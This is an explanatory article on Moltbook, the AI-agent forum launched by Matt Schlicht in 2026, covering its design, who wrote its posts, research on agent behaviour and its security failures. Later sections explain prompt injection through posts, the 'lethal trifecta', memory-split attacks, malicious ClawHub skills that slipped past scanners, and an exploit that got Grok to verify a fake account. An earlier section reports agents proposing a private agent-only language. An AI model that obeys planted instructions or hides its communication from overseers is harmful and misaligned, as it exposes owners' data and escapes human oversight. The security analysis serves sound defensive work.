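# Matt Schlicht and Moltbook, the social network for AI agents

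## Who Matt Schlicht is, and how and why Moltbook was built

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. As on Reddit, agents post in topic forums, called submolts, and comment and vote on one another's posts. Under the site's rules, humans may only read. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026, and Meta bought it that March.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks for its owner, such as organizing an email inbox or booking travel (NPR report carried by Michigan Public, 2026), whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. Agents reach Moltbook through its API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can send to another. Each account has an API key, a secret string that Gizmodo describes as the unique identifier that authenticates a user. Any program that has the key can act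 as that account.

The site drew attention partly because it grew so quickly. Two days after launch, the home page listed 32,912 agents. By the following Monday it listed 1.5 million, with more than 124,000 posts in nearly 15,000 submolts, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. The larger figure counts every registered account, including those that never posted. People also enjoyed the novelty of watching language models reply to each other in public, and some saw great significance in it. The Week's *Moltbook* reports that Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence.

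Schlicht said that AI had written all of Moltbook's code and that his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, was largely running the site. Making software by telling an AI what it should do, with little or no code written by hand, is called vibe coding. Schlicht had championed the method before, according to a Reuters report on CTech.

### From live video to chatbots

Schlicht did not go to college. In 2007 he broadcast someone playing the video game Halo 3 for 72 hours straight on Ustream, an early live-video site, and the traffic crashed the site, according to his posts on X recounted in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The next year he moved to Silicon Valley to work for Ustream's founders as an intern, and he stayed about four years. At first he phoned people to convince them that live video had respectable uses. Later he coached musicians and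 record labels. Schlicht told the podcaster Andrew Warner in *How 50 Cent, KISS, and Aerosmith are using Messenger marketing* that the sales slides expressed audience figures in jumbo jets and football stadiums.

Two start-ups followed, and both closed. Tracks.by, which went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, helped celebrities promote themselves online and made no money. ZapChain was a discussion site that Schlicht compared to Reddit, except that contributors earned tiny amounts of bitcoin instead of points. It caught on only among bitcoin enthusiasts.

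Schlicht turned next to chatbots. When Facebook let outside developers build bots for its Messenger app in 2016, he interviewed investors and platform staff and wrote a beginner's guide. He built an online publication, *Chatbots Magazine*, around the guide and opened it to other writers. By April 20, Mutchler (2016) was recommending the guide in the magazine. By the time of the Warner interview, Schlicht put the magazine's readership at a quarter of a million a month.

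In May 2016 Schlicht founded Octane AI with Ben Parr, a former co-editor of the news site Mashable, and Leif K-Brooks, creator of the anonymous chat site Omegle. The investment firm Boost VC provided the first $250,000 when the company had a slide deck but no product. By November Octane AI had raised $1.5 million in a round led by General Catalyst and was powering Messenger bots for 50 Cent, Aerosmith and KISS. It later moved into software for online shops, including quizzes that recommend products. Schlicht also helped start YesNoError, an AI venture with its own cryptocurrency token.

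In its launch announcement, which included the heading "Every Business Will Have a Chatbot", Octane AI (2016) predicted that chatbots would become the primary way businesses and customers communicate. Schlicht promised in the announcement that a business could build one in minutes "without the need to code anything", much like the promise of vibe coding ten years later.

Schlicht has since given two explanations of why Messenger bots fell short. He told Warner that people rarely do as they are told, and won't go and look for a bot just because they hear it is great. Octane AI therefore put a Messenger checkbox under the "Add to Cart" button in online shops, so that a shop could message customers who left without paying. According to Schlicht, 10% of those who got the message went on to buy. In February 2026, he said on the live tech talk show TBPN that the bots were "really, really stupid"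 because large language models did not exist yet.

The second explanation is too simple, because Octane AI found a use for the same stupid bots once it had worked out how to get them in front of people. The bots' stupidity and the difficulty of reaching people are both relevant to Moltbook, where a language model writes the posts and a timer brings visitors back.

### How an agent joins

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, open-source software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. An owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, and gives it orders through a messaging app. Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and in early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name resembled Claude, so on January 27 Steinberger changed it to Moltbot, which fit the project's lobster theme. Three days later he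 renamed it OpenClaw. Moltbook launched between those two changes, and its name combines Moltbot and Facebook.

OpenClaw agents pick up new abilities from skills, which are files of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Moltbook is itself a skill, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, copied out the important parts two days after launch. Joining went like this:

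1. The owner sends the agent a message with a link to Moltbook's skill file and an instruction to follow it.
2. The agent downloads the skill and three companion files, covering periodic check-ins, messaging and technical details, and saves them in its own skills folder.
3. Using commands from the skill, the agent registers an account through the API and sends its owner a claim link.
4. The owner posts on X to verify ownership, which ties the agent to a human's account there.
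5. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", the list of jobs that OpenClaw repeats at intervals. The new entry has it fetch a further instruction file from the site, follow whatever that file contains, and record the time of the visit.

From then on, the agent returns without being told to. It sends commands to the API to read the feed, post, comment, vote or open a new submolt. Schlicht told NBC News that agents check in about every 30 minutes. The skill file that Willison copied on January 30 set the interval at four hours or more, so Schlicht's figure is probably a rough description rather than a setting every agent shared.

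Schlicht designed Moltbook this way on purpose. He argued on TBPN that an agent has no use for buttons and pages, so a social network built for agents first should consist of a skill file and an API. He also said that Moltbook does not suggest topics. An agent's posts draw on what it has accumulated from working with its owner, so an agent whose owner talks a lot about physics will probably post about physics.

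The X post in step four also advertised Moltbook. Schlicht had learned a decade earlier that announcing a bot does not bring people to it. For about three hours after launch nobody used the site, and he was messaging a friend who had an OpenClaw agent, begging him to sign it up. He credits the later growth to the claiming step, because each new agent's owner posted publicly where other owners could see it.

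### What Schlicht wanted

Schlicht had bought a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to try OpenClaw on. In a New York Times interview that Lichtenberg quotes, he said he wanted his agent to have a purpose "more than just managing to-dos or answering emails". He decided to make the agent, which he named Clawd Clawderberg after Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of the first social network for AI agents. On X, he described the network as somewhere for bots to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind. Relaxing", according to Fortune (2026).

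Schlicht gave his fullest account of where this was meant to lead in the TBPN interview of February 2. An agent already has a job, he said, and a relationship with the person it works for. Moltbook adds "a third space where it interacts with other bots". Some investors had asked how he would stop humans from influencing the bots. He thought the question missed the point, because anyone could put a million bots into a simulation, and it would be "the most boring thing ever". He was interested in an agent that carries some of its owner's personality, mostly does as it is told, and sometimes does something surprising. He compared it to Tamagotchi and Pokémon.

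Schlicht imagines a future in which every person is "paired with a bot in the digital world". The bot would work for its human and spend its off hours venting and making friends with other bots, much as people with jobs scroll through TikTok. He also imagines people and their bots making each other famous. If President Trump joined Moltbook, Trump's bot would be popular at once, and an unknown person could become famous because their bot did.

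The most concrete plan was for "central AI agent identity on Moltbook", modeled on Facebook's login system. Just as people can sign in to other companies' sites with their Facebook account, an agent would use one Moltbook identity on other services. Developers who built on the platform would gain access to its agents. Some of this may already have been under construction. On February 1, the cybersecurity firm Wiz found tables called "identity_verifications" and "developer_apps" in the site's database, according to the timeline in its *Hacking Moltbook*. Schlicht also wanted Y Combinator to invite start-ups to build on Moltbook. He said making money was not the main focus yet.

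Schlicht also planned for humans to be the audience. He compared the site to the television contest *Survivor*, with the bots on a large island and "AI producers" deciding where to point the cameras, so that people could find the good moments and share them on X, TikTok and YouTube.

An agent returns to Moltbook because its task list includes an entry to do so. This gives little support to the suggestion, in talk of relaxing and venting, that agents have needs. The business idea does not depend on agents having needs either. Schlicht noted that new social networks tend to fade when people get bored and stop posting, whereas agents are "just going to keep doing it" and would keep supplying material for humans to watch. That is a commercial advantage if people find the material worth watching.

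Lichtenberg raises a more cynical possibility, that Moltbook was guerrilla marketing for Octane AI, which sells agents to online shops. The TBPN interview is poor evidence for this, because Schlicht pitched Moltbook to a large audience and mentioned Octane AI only as a venture in Messenger bots that "didn't work out".

### How much of the work the agent did

The claim that an AI agent built and ran Moltbook covers several jobs. The evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others, and nearly all of it comes from Schlicht.

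Schlicht decided what to build, and he has never said otherwise. He chose the purpose, gave the agent the role of founder, picked its name and settled on a site that programs would use through an API. According to Platformer, he explained to the agent his vision of a Reddit-like network where only agents could post directly. He told TBPN that he had been thinking about a similar idea for a while, a game like World of Warcraft in which the player talks to an AI character that only partly listens. None of these accounts credits the agent, Clawd Clawderberg, with a design decision.

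The claim is strongest for the code. "I didn't write one line of code for @moltbook", Schlicht posted on X on January 30, adding that he had supplied "a vision for the technical architecture" and AI had done the rest. Tech Edition's *Moltbook exposes user credentials after an AI-built platform flaw* reproduces the post. There is no particular reason to doubt it. Coding agents could produce a simple forum in early 2026, and Schlicht was never the programmer in his own companies. K-Brooks built the first version of Octane AI's product, and Schlicht told Warner that anyone who looked at his code would find it "functional and very ugly".

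But the post credits "AI" and does not name Clawd Clawderberg. Lichtenberg writes that the agent built the site from scratch on Schlicht's instructions, while Fortune reports that Schlicht and the agent coded it together. On TBPN, Schlicht said that he had "vibe coded it" over a weekend, but Platformer reports that the work started on Wednesday, January 28, the day of the launch. Schlicht also said on TBPN that he works every day with three AI coding tools, Cursor, Codex and Claude Code, but he did not say whether he used any of them for Moltbook. A language model probably wrote the code, but it is unclear whether it did so as the OpenClaw agent or through Schlicht using a coding tool.

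According to an NBC News interview with Schlicht, quoted in The Week, he had "largely handed the reins" of the site's daily running to the agent, which was reading new posts, making announcements and welcoming users. "I have no idea what he's doing", Schlicht said. The remark was meant to convey how independent the agent was, and it may well do so, but it also means that Schlicht, the main witness to the agent's work, was not checking it.

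An OpenClaw agent can easily greet newcomers and post announcements, but it is less clear that one can moderate a site. Within Moltbook's first week, Platformer found a lot of spam and coordinated manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters. When the TBPN hosts asked how Schlicht would stop agents from leaking their owners' private information, he said there was "gonna be a protection layer" that would check posts before they went up. Clawd Clawderberg was therefore not yet screening posts this way.

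Human involvement is clearest in the repairs, because there were outside witnesses. Agents helped find bugs. One opened a submolt for reporting faults in Moltbook, and others began posting the error messages they got from the API, which Schlicht called very useful. He did not know whether a person had prompted the first agent, and said he did not care. He said "we" then fixed the bugs, but did not say who "we" were.

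Wiz's researchers contacted the site's maintainer about the serious fault in its database by direct message on X on the evening of January 31. The fixes took four rounds over the next few hours, and Wiz was still finding new holes after the third. Jameson O'Reilly, a hacker who had discovered the same fault independently, told 404 Media that Schlicht responded to an offer of help by saying, "I'm just going to give everything to AI" (*Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*). If that is accurate, an AI probably wrote at least some of the patches, but only after outsiders had found the problem and a human had read their message.

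## What the agents posted, and how much of it was their own

On January 30, two days after launch, the two most upvoted posts on Moltbook were less strange than the ones that reached the newspapers. The first was an agent's account of a coding job it had handled well. The second, in Chinese, was about how agents forget things when their software shortens a record of past work that has grown too long. The agent that wrote it had forgotten its Moltbook account and registered a second one. The blogger Scott Alexander described both posts in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* (2026).

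### The posts that made the site famous

An agent called Memeothy founded a religion, Crustafarianism. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the founding post, on January 29, declared the Church of Molt open, with 63 seats for prophets remaining. The religion soon had five tenets and a scripture, the Book of Molt, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). Memeothy's owner, who goes by rk online, said the agent had done it "while I slept". Alexander doubted this in a second essay, *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*. Agents abandoned most of their projects almost at once, so he guessed that a religion still going after three days had a person guiding it, or a prompt telling the agent to keep working on it.

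Posts on consciousness began on the first evening. In the seventh post on the site, an agent called Dominus asked whether it was "experiencing something" when it researched a subject and updated its memory files, or was only executing instructions. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) found no proof in the post's timing that a machine wrote it. But that night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too fast for anyone to type. Its comments describe an owner who tells it to "figure it out" when it asks for direction.

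The essay *Moltbook: Social for a Different Species* attributes the line "The humans are screenshotting us" to an agent called eudaemon_0. The agent was answering nervous humans more than complaining, and it told other agents to keep building. It also campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and often brought up the messaging app it preferred, which Alexander found its owner had made. Lewis counted 310 posts and 6,224 comments from the account in eleven days. Nearly half the comments came less than five seconds after the one before, so software was clearly doing the posting.

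Platformer reported that other agents responded to the screenshot post by proposing an "agent-only language for private communication", and that several posts about private communication appeared to promote commercial services. One agent, void_watcher, published a language called Moltspeak, which had four words for "I": one each for the current session, one of several copies running at once, the underlying model, and a self pieced together from summaries. But void_watcher posted the vocabulary on a public forum with English definitions, so the language couldn't keep anything private. The agent stopped posting on February 2, before producing the second version it had mentioned.

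### How the first reactions changed

Musk's remark about the singularity was one of many excited reactions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, "takeoff" being the point when AI begins to advance extremely fast. Platformer reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake. By February 2 he was also calling the site "a dumpster fire", in remarks quoted in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026). He noted that people had put language models in a loop to talk to each other before, but he was mostly warning about security. He said he had tried the system only on an isolated machine, and "even then I was scared".

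Willison's view changed less than Alexander's because it had been mixed from the start. In the same post, he called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet and described much of it as "science fiction slop". He liked the practical posts, such as an agent's explanation of how it had learned to control its owner's Android phone. Alexander called the posts the work of "a bizarre and beautiful new lifeform" on January 30, but three days later his verdict was "not too real yet".

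Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that Moltbook was the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. He predicted that agents would trade cryptocurrency with each other, pay humans to do tasks, and try to influence future models through their posts. Fake posts do little to weaken Clark's point, which was about what happens when many people's agents share a public space. The press was less enthusiastic by the end of the week. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a February 6 article in MIT Technology Review headlined "Moltbook Was Peak AI Theater".

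### How many agents there were

Moltbook listed 1.5 million registered agents, and Wiz found about 17,000 owners in the exposed database, or about 88 agents per owner. That average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because a single program could register accounts in bulk. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the database, told Huamani that he had his own agent register 1 million users. If the site's total included those, the remaining half million accounts average about 29 per owner.

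Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". This may describe the accounts correctly, but it does not show who wrote the posts. Most registered agents never posted. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found only 6,159 active agents in the first three and a half days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found 184,909 in the first eight months, about 12% of the 1.5 million registered.

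The number of accounts an owner has also need not be related to how the owner uses them. Someone with 88 agents might let them all post on their own, while someone with one agent might dictate every word.

### Who wrote the posts

An owner could give an agent the exact text of a post, suggest a subject, or just tell it to take part. Anyone with an account's API key could also post directly, without the agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Huamani that the site probably contained a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on subjects that humans had chosen.

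Some of the most shared material was fake. Platformer lists a post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details, and another about a test in which agents had to click 10,000 times in under a second to prove they were bots. According to Li, Stewart found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't* reports that some of the marketers sold messaging apps for AI, and that their screenshots showed agents discussing the need for such apps.

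Impersonation was easy too. An account claiming to be Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, posted about its love for Musk. It had passed the ownership check on X because someone used what they called an exploit to get the real Grok to confirm it. A security professional who later posed as a bot found that the agents did not seem to notice. According to Slashdot's *A Security Researcher Went 'Undercover' on Moltbook*, attempts at conversation got silence or spam, and one bot tried to recruit the researcher into a digital church.

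These cases prove that people could get in, but not that they wrote most of what was there. Alexander tested whether an agent would write similar material itself by asking his own copy of Claude to take part, and it made comments much like everyone else's. He also pointed out that comments were arriving too fast for people to be writing them all. His test shows that a model can produce typical Moltbook text without a human writing the words, but not that any particular famous post was produced that way. Alexander warned that any especially interesting post might have started with a human.

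He then searched X for the prompts owners were using, but only four people or agents were willing to discuss them. Most of the prompts amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". Four is a tiny sample, and people who had scripted their agents closely had little reason to say so.

#### What the timing of posts can show

Li tried to use timing to separate autonomous activity from human-prompted activity. OpenClaw wakes an agent at intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, but a human can prompt it at any moment. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and the score rises as the gaps become more uneven. Li counted accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure,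 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were ambiguous.

Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six famous themes, and none of these accounts posted at clearly regular times. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. The first post hostile to humans came from an account whose timing was ambiguous. Hostile posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts after a 44-hour shutdown in early February, which Li takes as a sign that they depended on people.

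However, an agent can post irregularly without human intervention, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes on schedule. Suppose an agent visits every four hours and has a probability *p* of posting each time. Its score will be √(1 − *p*), so an agent that posts on half its visits scores about 0.7, in Li's ambiguous range. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. Lewis adds other causes of uneven gaps between posts, including replies triggered by mentions, limits on API use, and laptops that shut down. The 15.3% is therefore probably too low as an estimate of how many agents posted unprompted.

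Li relies on the shutdown to confirm the method, but describes it in two conflicting ways. In the first, every agent's owner had to log it in again, and accounts with irregular timing came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In the second, agents on a regular schedule didn't need their owners to log them in and resumed before the humans returned.

The post that Li identifies as the first on consciousness shows how hard it is to tell whether a human or an agent wrote something. It discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li thought it was sophisticated enough to suggest a human writer. It is very likely the post by Dominus that Lewis cites, titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". If so, the account Li thought was human-influenced also published long comments less than a second apart. Either way, sophistication is weak evidence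 of a human writer, since language models could write fluently on all three subjects by 2026.

But speed does not prove independence either, because a program may write and send comments while a person decides their purpose. Four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in the main part of Li's data, nearly all on February 5, and when they commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. Li attributes these comments to a human-run operation, although no one could have typed them by hand.

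Moltbook later added a reverse CAPTCHA, a challenge meant to verify that an account is run by an AI. Lewis reports that the site briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing it, then reinstated the account. An agent that refuses, as a precaution, to follow instructions in the site's content will fail a challenge delivered there. A person can have a language model solve the challenge and then post whatever they like.

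Language models probably wrote most of the text on Moltbook. Human influence is much more visible in the small part that became famous, where owners had products to promote, and people faked screenshots and prompted agents to write something that would spread.

### Why so much of it was about consciousness

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that the science fiction did not surprise him. Models learn from Reddit posts and stories about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with the usual AI themes. This training explains the style well, but not everything the agents wrote about. Lewis points out that the models in use during the first week had finished training before Moltbook existed. When agents discussed the site, they must have been drawing on their files and posts they had just read.

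The conversation may also have gone in this direction because many agents ran on Claude. Alexander recalls Anthropic reporting that two copies of Claude left to talk freely drift toward "cosmic bliss". That fits Holtz's count of the early posts and comments, in which "consciousness" appeared about 62 times per thousand messages.

However, OpenClaw's own files also encouraged a reflective tone. By April, its default personality file opened with the statement that the agent was not a chatbot and was "becoming someone". Lewis thinks such instructions are a more likely source of the tone than training data, because people arguing about philosophy online are rarely reflective. Someone would have to run different models with the same files to separate the model's habits from the effect of the files.

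Moltbook's instructions also had some influence. Schlicht said that the site did not suggest topics, but its skill file included the suggestion "share something you helped your human with today". Li found that only 2.46% of posts closely followed the file's suggestions. The phrase "my human", which also appears in the file, was in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown.

Training, Claude's habits and the instruction files can together explain why thousands of agents wrote similar posts without anyone telling them what to write. Owners' prompts better explain the pirate, the rabbi and other stock characters that Alexander came across, and perhaps a religion that kept going.

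### Whether the agents formed a society

Even if agents wrote the posts, they may not have been having meaningful conversations. Of the 115,031 comments Holtz collected from the first three and a half days, 93.5% received no reply. Posts usually got a first comment within half a minute, and then the conversation stopped. More than a third of all messages were exact copies of others. Agents had created 4,532 submolts, but only 486 contained a post. This matches Alexander's impression that agents were much better at founding things than at continuing them. He attributed this to the models of the time, which could manage tasks of about four hours without human help.

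A longer study also found little sustained conversation. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, gathered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They found that 91.4% of agents that started a thread never came back to it, whereas on Reddit 30–40% of people who start a thread take part in the discussion. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. A program trained to recognize arguments classified 64.6% of comments as neither supporting nor disputing the post above them.

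Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that the agents' apparent lack of interest in one another was probably due, at least in part, to a step missing from their instructions. They identified six changes across 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and checked what happened after each. Agents responded immediately to hard limits, such as a cap on how often they could post. But they ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist that agents run on each visit.

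De Marzo and colleagues found more human-looking behavior in 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, in a paper revised in October 2026. As on human platforms, a few posts attracted most of the discussion, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in proportion to a post's age. Voting differed from Reddit, where a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it got only about six times as many.

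These similarities are weak evidence of a society. Holtz notes that such patterns also arise in networks with no social life, for instance when many users react separately to whatever is most visible. De Marzo and colleagues found that large discussions on Moltbook grew by adding parallel replies, while reply chains got hardly any longer, as one would expect if agents were mostly answering the original post. They also found that the number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

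*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) also tested whether agents changed through contact with one another, as members of a society should. It converted posts into numerical representations of their meaning and tracked them over time. The average content of the site stabilized within days, but individual posts stayed as varied as before. Agents did not adjust to feedback or become more like the agents they interacted with, and no account stayed influential for long. The study attributes changes in an agent's posts to its model or starting prompt rather than to its interactions with other agents.

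At least one idea did spread among the agents, even though they rarely held conversations. An agent called AI-Noon, whose owner used it for Islamic prayer reminders, introduced the idea of *isnad*, the chain of narrators that scholars use to judge whether a saying of Muhammad is authentic. eudaemon_0 took it up as a way of checking who had written and vetted a skill. Lewis found the word in 4,618 posts and comments by other agents in the first twelve days, about 0.2% of everything posted, and 69% of those named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. Alexander suspected that eudaemon_0 kept repeating AI-Noon's ideas because its owner's messaging app held them permanently in the agent's prompt.

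## The exposed database and the danger to connected agents

On January 31, 2026, three days after Moltbook's launch, 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of any agent on the site. Jameson O'Reilly had found the fault, an exposed database, almost by accident. He had earlier written to Schlicht about a different flaw, apparently the one that got Grok onto Moltbook, and Schlicht replied that he would give everything to AI. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI to follow, then came across the database after a day without another reply. Researchers at Wiz independently found the same fault within minutes of starting to browse the site as ordinary visitors.

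Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service popular with vibe coders. Code in a visitor's browser can query a Supabase database directly, using a public key that anyone can find in the page's code. The key is harmless if the site has switched on row-level security, which uses rules to limit the rows of each table a visitor may see or change. For example, a rule might let owners see only their own email address. Moltbook had no such rules in force, so anyone with the public key could access the whole database. Wiz sent a request that should have been refused or returned nothing, and received the API keys of the site's most popular agents.

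Wiz found about 4.75 million exposed records, including API keys for about 1.5 million registered agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of the conversations, agents had given each other keys to OpenAI's services, so the exposure at Moltbook also put OpenAI accounts at risk. The database also held the codes that owners use to claim their agents. O'Reilly said owners had verified only a little over 16,000 accounts, according to Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*. A stranger could have claimed any of the other 1.47 million before its owner did.

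Visitors could also change what was in the database, which Wiz tested by rewriting a post. This was worse than being able to read private data, because someone who rewrote a popular post could put instructions in front of thousands of agents. O'Reilly described a subtler attack to Gizmodo, in which someone with an agent's API key could post instructions under the agent's name. The agent might trust them on its next visit because it would seem to have written them.

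The fault also makes it harder to know who wrote the early posts, since anyone who found it could have edited them or changed their votes. Neither O'Reilly nor Wiz reported signs that anyone had, but an outsider could not easily have told.

### The repair

Wiz's timeline runs for a little over three hours:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 31, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer on X |
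| 22:06 | Wiz reports the fault |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| February 1, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that it can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

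The 00:44 repair also stopped Wiz's Nagli from undoing his test edit, so Moltbook's team deleted the post a few hours later and thanked him. Schlicht did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but he asked O'Reilly to help secure the site.

Any API keys already copied from the database would still work after it was closed, until Moltbook replaced them. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that replacing them would lock every agent out, and that Schlicht would have no way to send the new ones unless he had recorded a contact for each owner. He assumed Schlicht had not done it. An online explainer, *What Is Moltbook?*, says the site later shut down temporarily and reset every agent's key. The explainer is not a strong source, but its claim is consistent with one of Li's two accounts of the early-February shutdown, in which owners had to log their agents in again.

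### Whether vibe coding was to blame

Schlicht had announced that he wrote none of the code, so critics quickly blamed vibe coding. CTech's *The revolutionary AI social network is largely humans operating fleets of bots* argued that people rarely review vibe-coded projects to professional standards, and that the creators often know little about security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* concluded that humans must check AI-written code before release. On a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss, John Carlin called the fault "about as fundamental a security failure as you can have".

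Wiz agreed that configuration needs human review, but it traced the fault to a single Supabase setting and emphasized safer defaults more. AI assistants that set up Supabase databases could automatically turn on row-level security, and hosting services could scan new sites for exposed credentials. Neither Nagli nor O'Reilly wanted to slow vibe coding down. O'Reilly told 404 Media that two short database commands would have protected the API keys. He also pointed out that experienced programmers have been making mistakes like these for decades.

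Safer defaults would probably have helped Moltbook more than a general rule about review, because a person who has never heard of row-level security can't ask for it or notice that it is missing. But the problem involved more than a single setting. The repairs went table by table, and blocking people from reading the data still left them able to change it. A coding agent could also undo a safe default. If row-level security is on but has no rules, the database returns nothing, and an agent told to get the page working might write a rule that lets everyone in. Someone still has to test the finished site as a stranger would, which took Wiz a few minutes.

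### How a post can give an agent orders

The repair stopped strangers from rewriting other agents' posts, but they could still plant instructions in their own posts, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarize the day's gardening posts. One post contains ordinary advice about tomatoes, followed by an instruction for any agent reading it to end its next message with "rhubarb". The agent follows the instruction and sends its owner a good summary that ends with "rhubarb".

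The trick works because a language model receives its owner's request and the post as one text and can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. Newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions, but none does so every time.

How much damage an instruction can do depends on what the agent has access to. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

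- The agent can read private data.
- It reads content that strangers can write.
- It can send information out.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) names lasting memory as a further risk. An attacker could split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces, which the agent saves on different days and later combines. A filter that checks each message separately might find nothing wrong. The company, which sells security products, was describing what OpenClaw's design allows, not an attack it had seen.

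An OpenClaw agent usually has private data and a lasting memory before it joins Moltbook. The site adds a steady supply of text from strangers and a public place to post, so even an agent whose cautious owner had kept it away from both would meet all four conditions once it signed up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one malicious post could spread through the whole network, because agents take each other's output as input. The agents tend to ignore replies, which might slow the spread, but a post that told agents to publish copies of it would not need replies to spread.

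The site's own instructions are a separate risk because agents regularly download a file from Moltbook and do what it says. Two days after launch, Willison wrote that everyone had better hope the site's owner stayed honest and nobody broke in. Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies that Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5. After that, a malicious version of the file could have reached most running agents within half an hour. Wiz did not report being able to change the file.

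### Skills from strangers

Agents can also pick up hostile instructions by installing a skill. OpenClaw users share skills on a public site called ClawHub, and any scripts in them run on the owner's computer. O'Reilly told 404 Media that he had uploaded a skill called "What Would Elon Do" to show how easily this could be abused. It only displayed a message telling people he had hacked them. He also wrote a script that added 4,000 fake downloads, because ClawHub users relied on the download count to judge whether a skill was safe.

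Other people uploaded skills that did real damage. Fortune reported that the group OpenSourceMalware found 14 skills within days that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers. One reached ClawHub's front page, where it tricked people into pasting a command that downloaded scripts to steal data or cryptocurrency. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, later found skills that stole information from Macs, some of them after ClawHub had begun scanning uploads. One skill got past the scanners because its file was too large for them to check. Unit 42 blames careless documentation, rather than malice, for the vast majority of cases in which a skill behaves differently from its description.

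Of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected from Moltbook posts and comments, 48.4% led to ClawHub. Most of the links were in comments and looked like automated spam.

### How many posts were dangerous

Estimates run from about 1.5% to 18% of posts, mainly because researchers counted different things.

In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) found planted instructions in 506 of 19,802 posts from the first three days, or 2.6%. One account wrote 60 of these, almost all copies of a post with hidden text asking agents for upvotes and follows. Riegler said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had told the worst accounts to behave this way. Riegler and Gautam say their findings prove that such manipulation is effective, but they counted attempts and did not measure how many agents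 obeyed. They also call the 1.5 million registered agents a possible "dormant botnet", but many of those accounts were created by scripts and probably had no agent behind them.

The 18.4% figure in Manik and Wang's *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) is the share of 39,026 posts containing at least one word or phrase that might prompt action, such as "run", "use", "should" or "how to". This category is broad enough to include a recipe. Manik and Wang also found that these posts drew a larger share of warnings than other posts, which they took as a sign that agents were enforcing norms without human help. But they identified warnings by keywords too, so a comment calling an investment "risky" could count. They had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. Zerhoudi and colleagues, with far more data, found no evidence of agents enforcing norms, and only 1,084 of 6.7 million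 comments had received a downvote.

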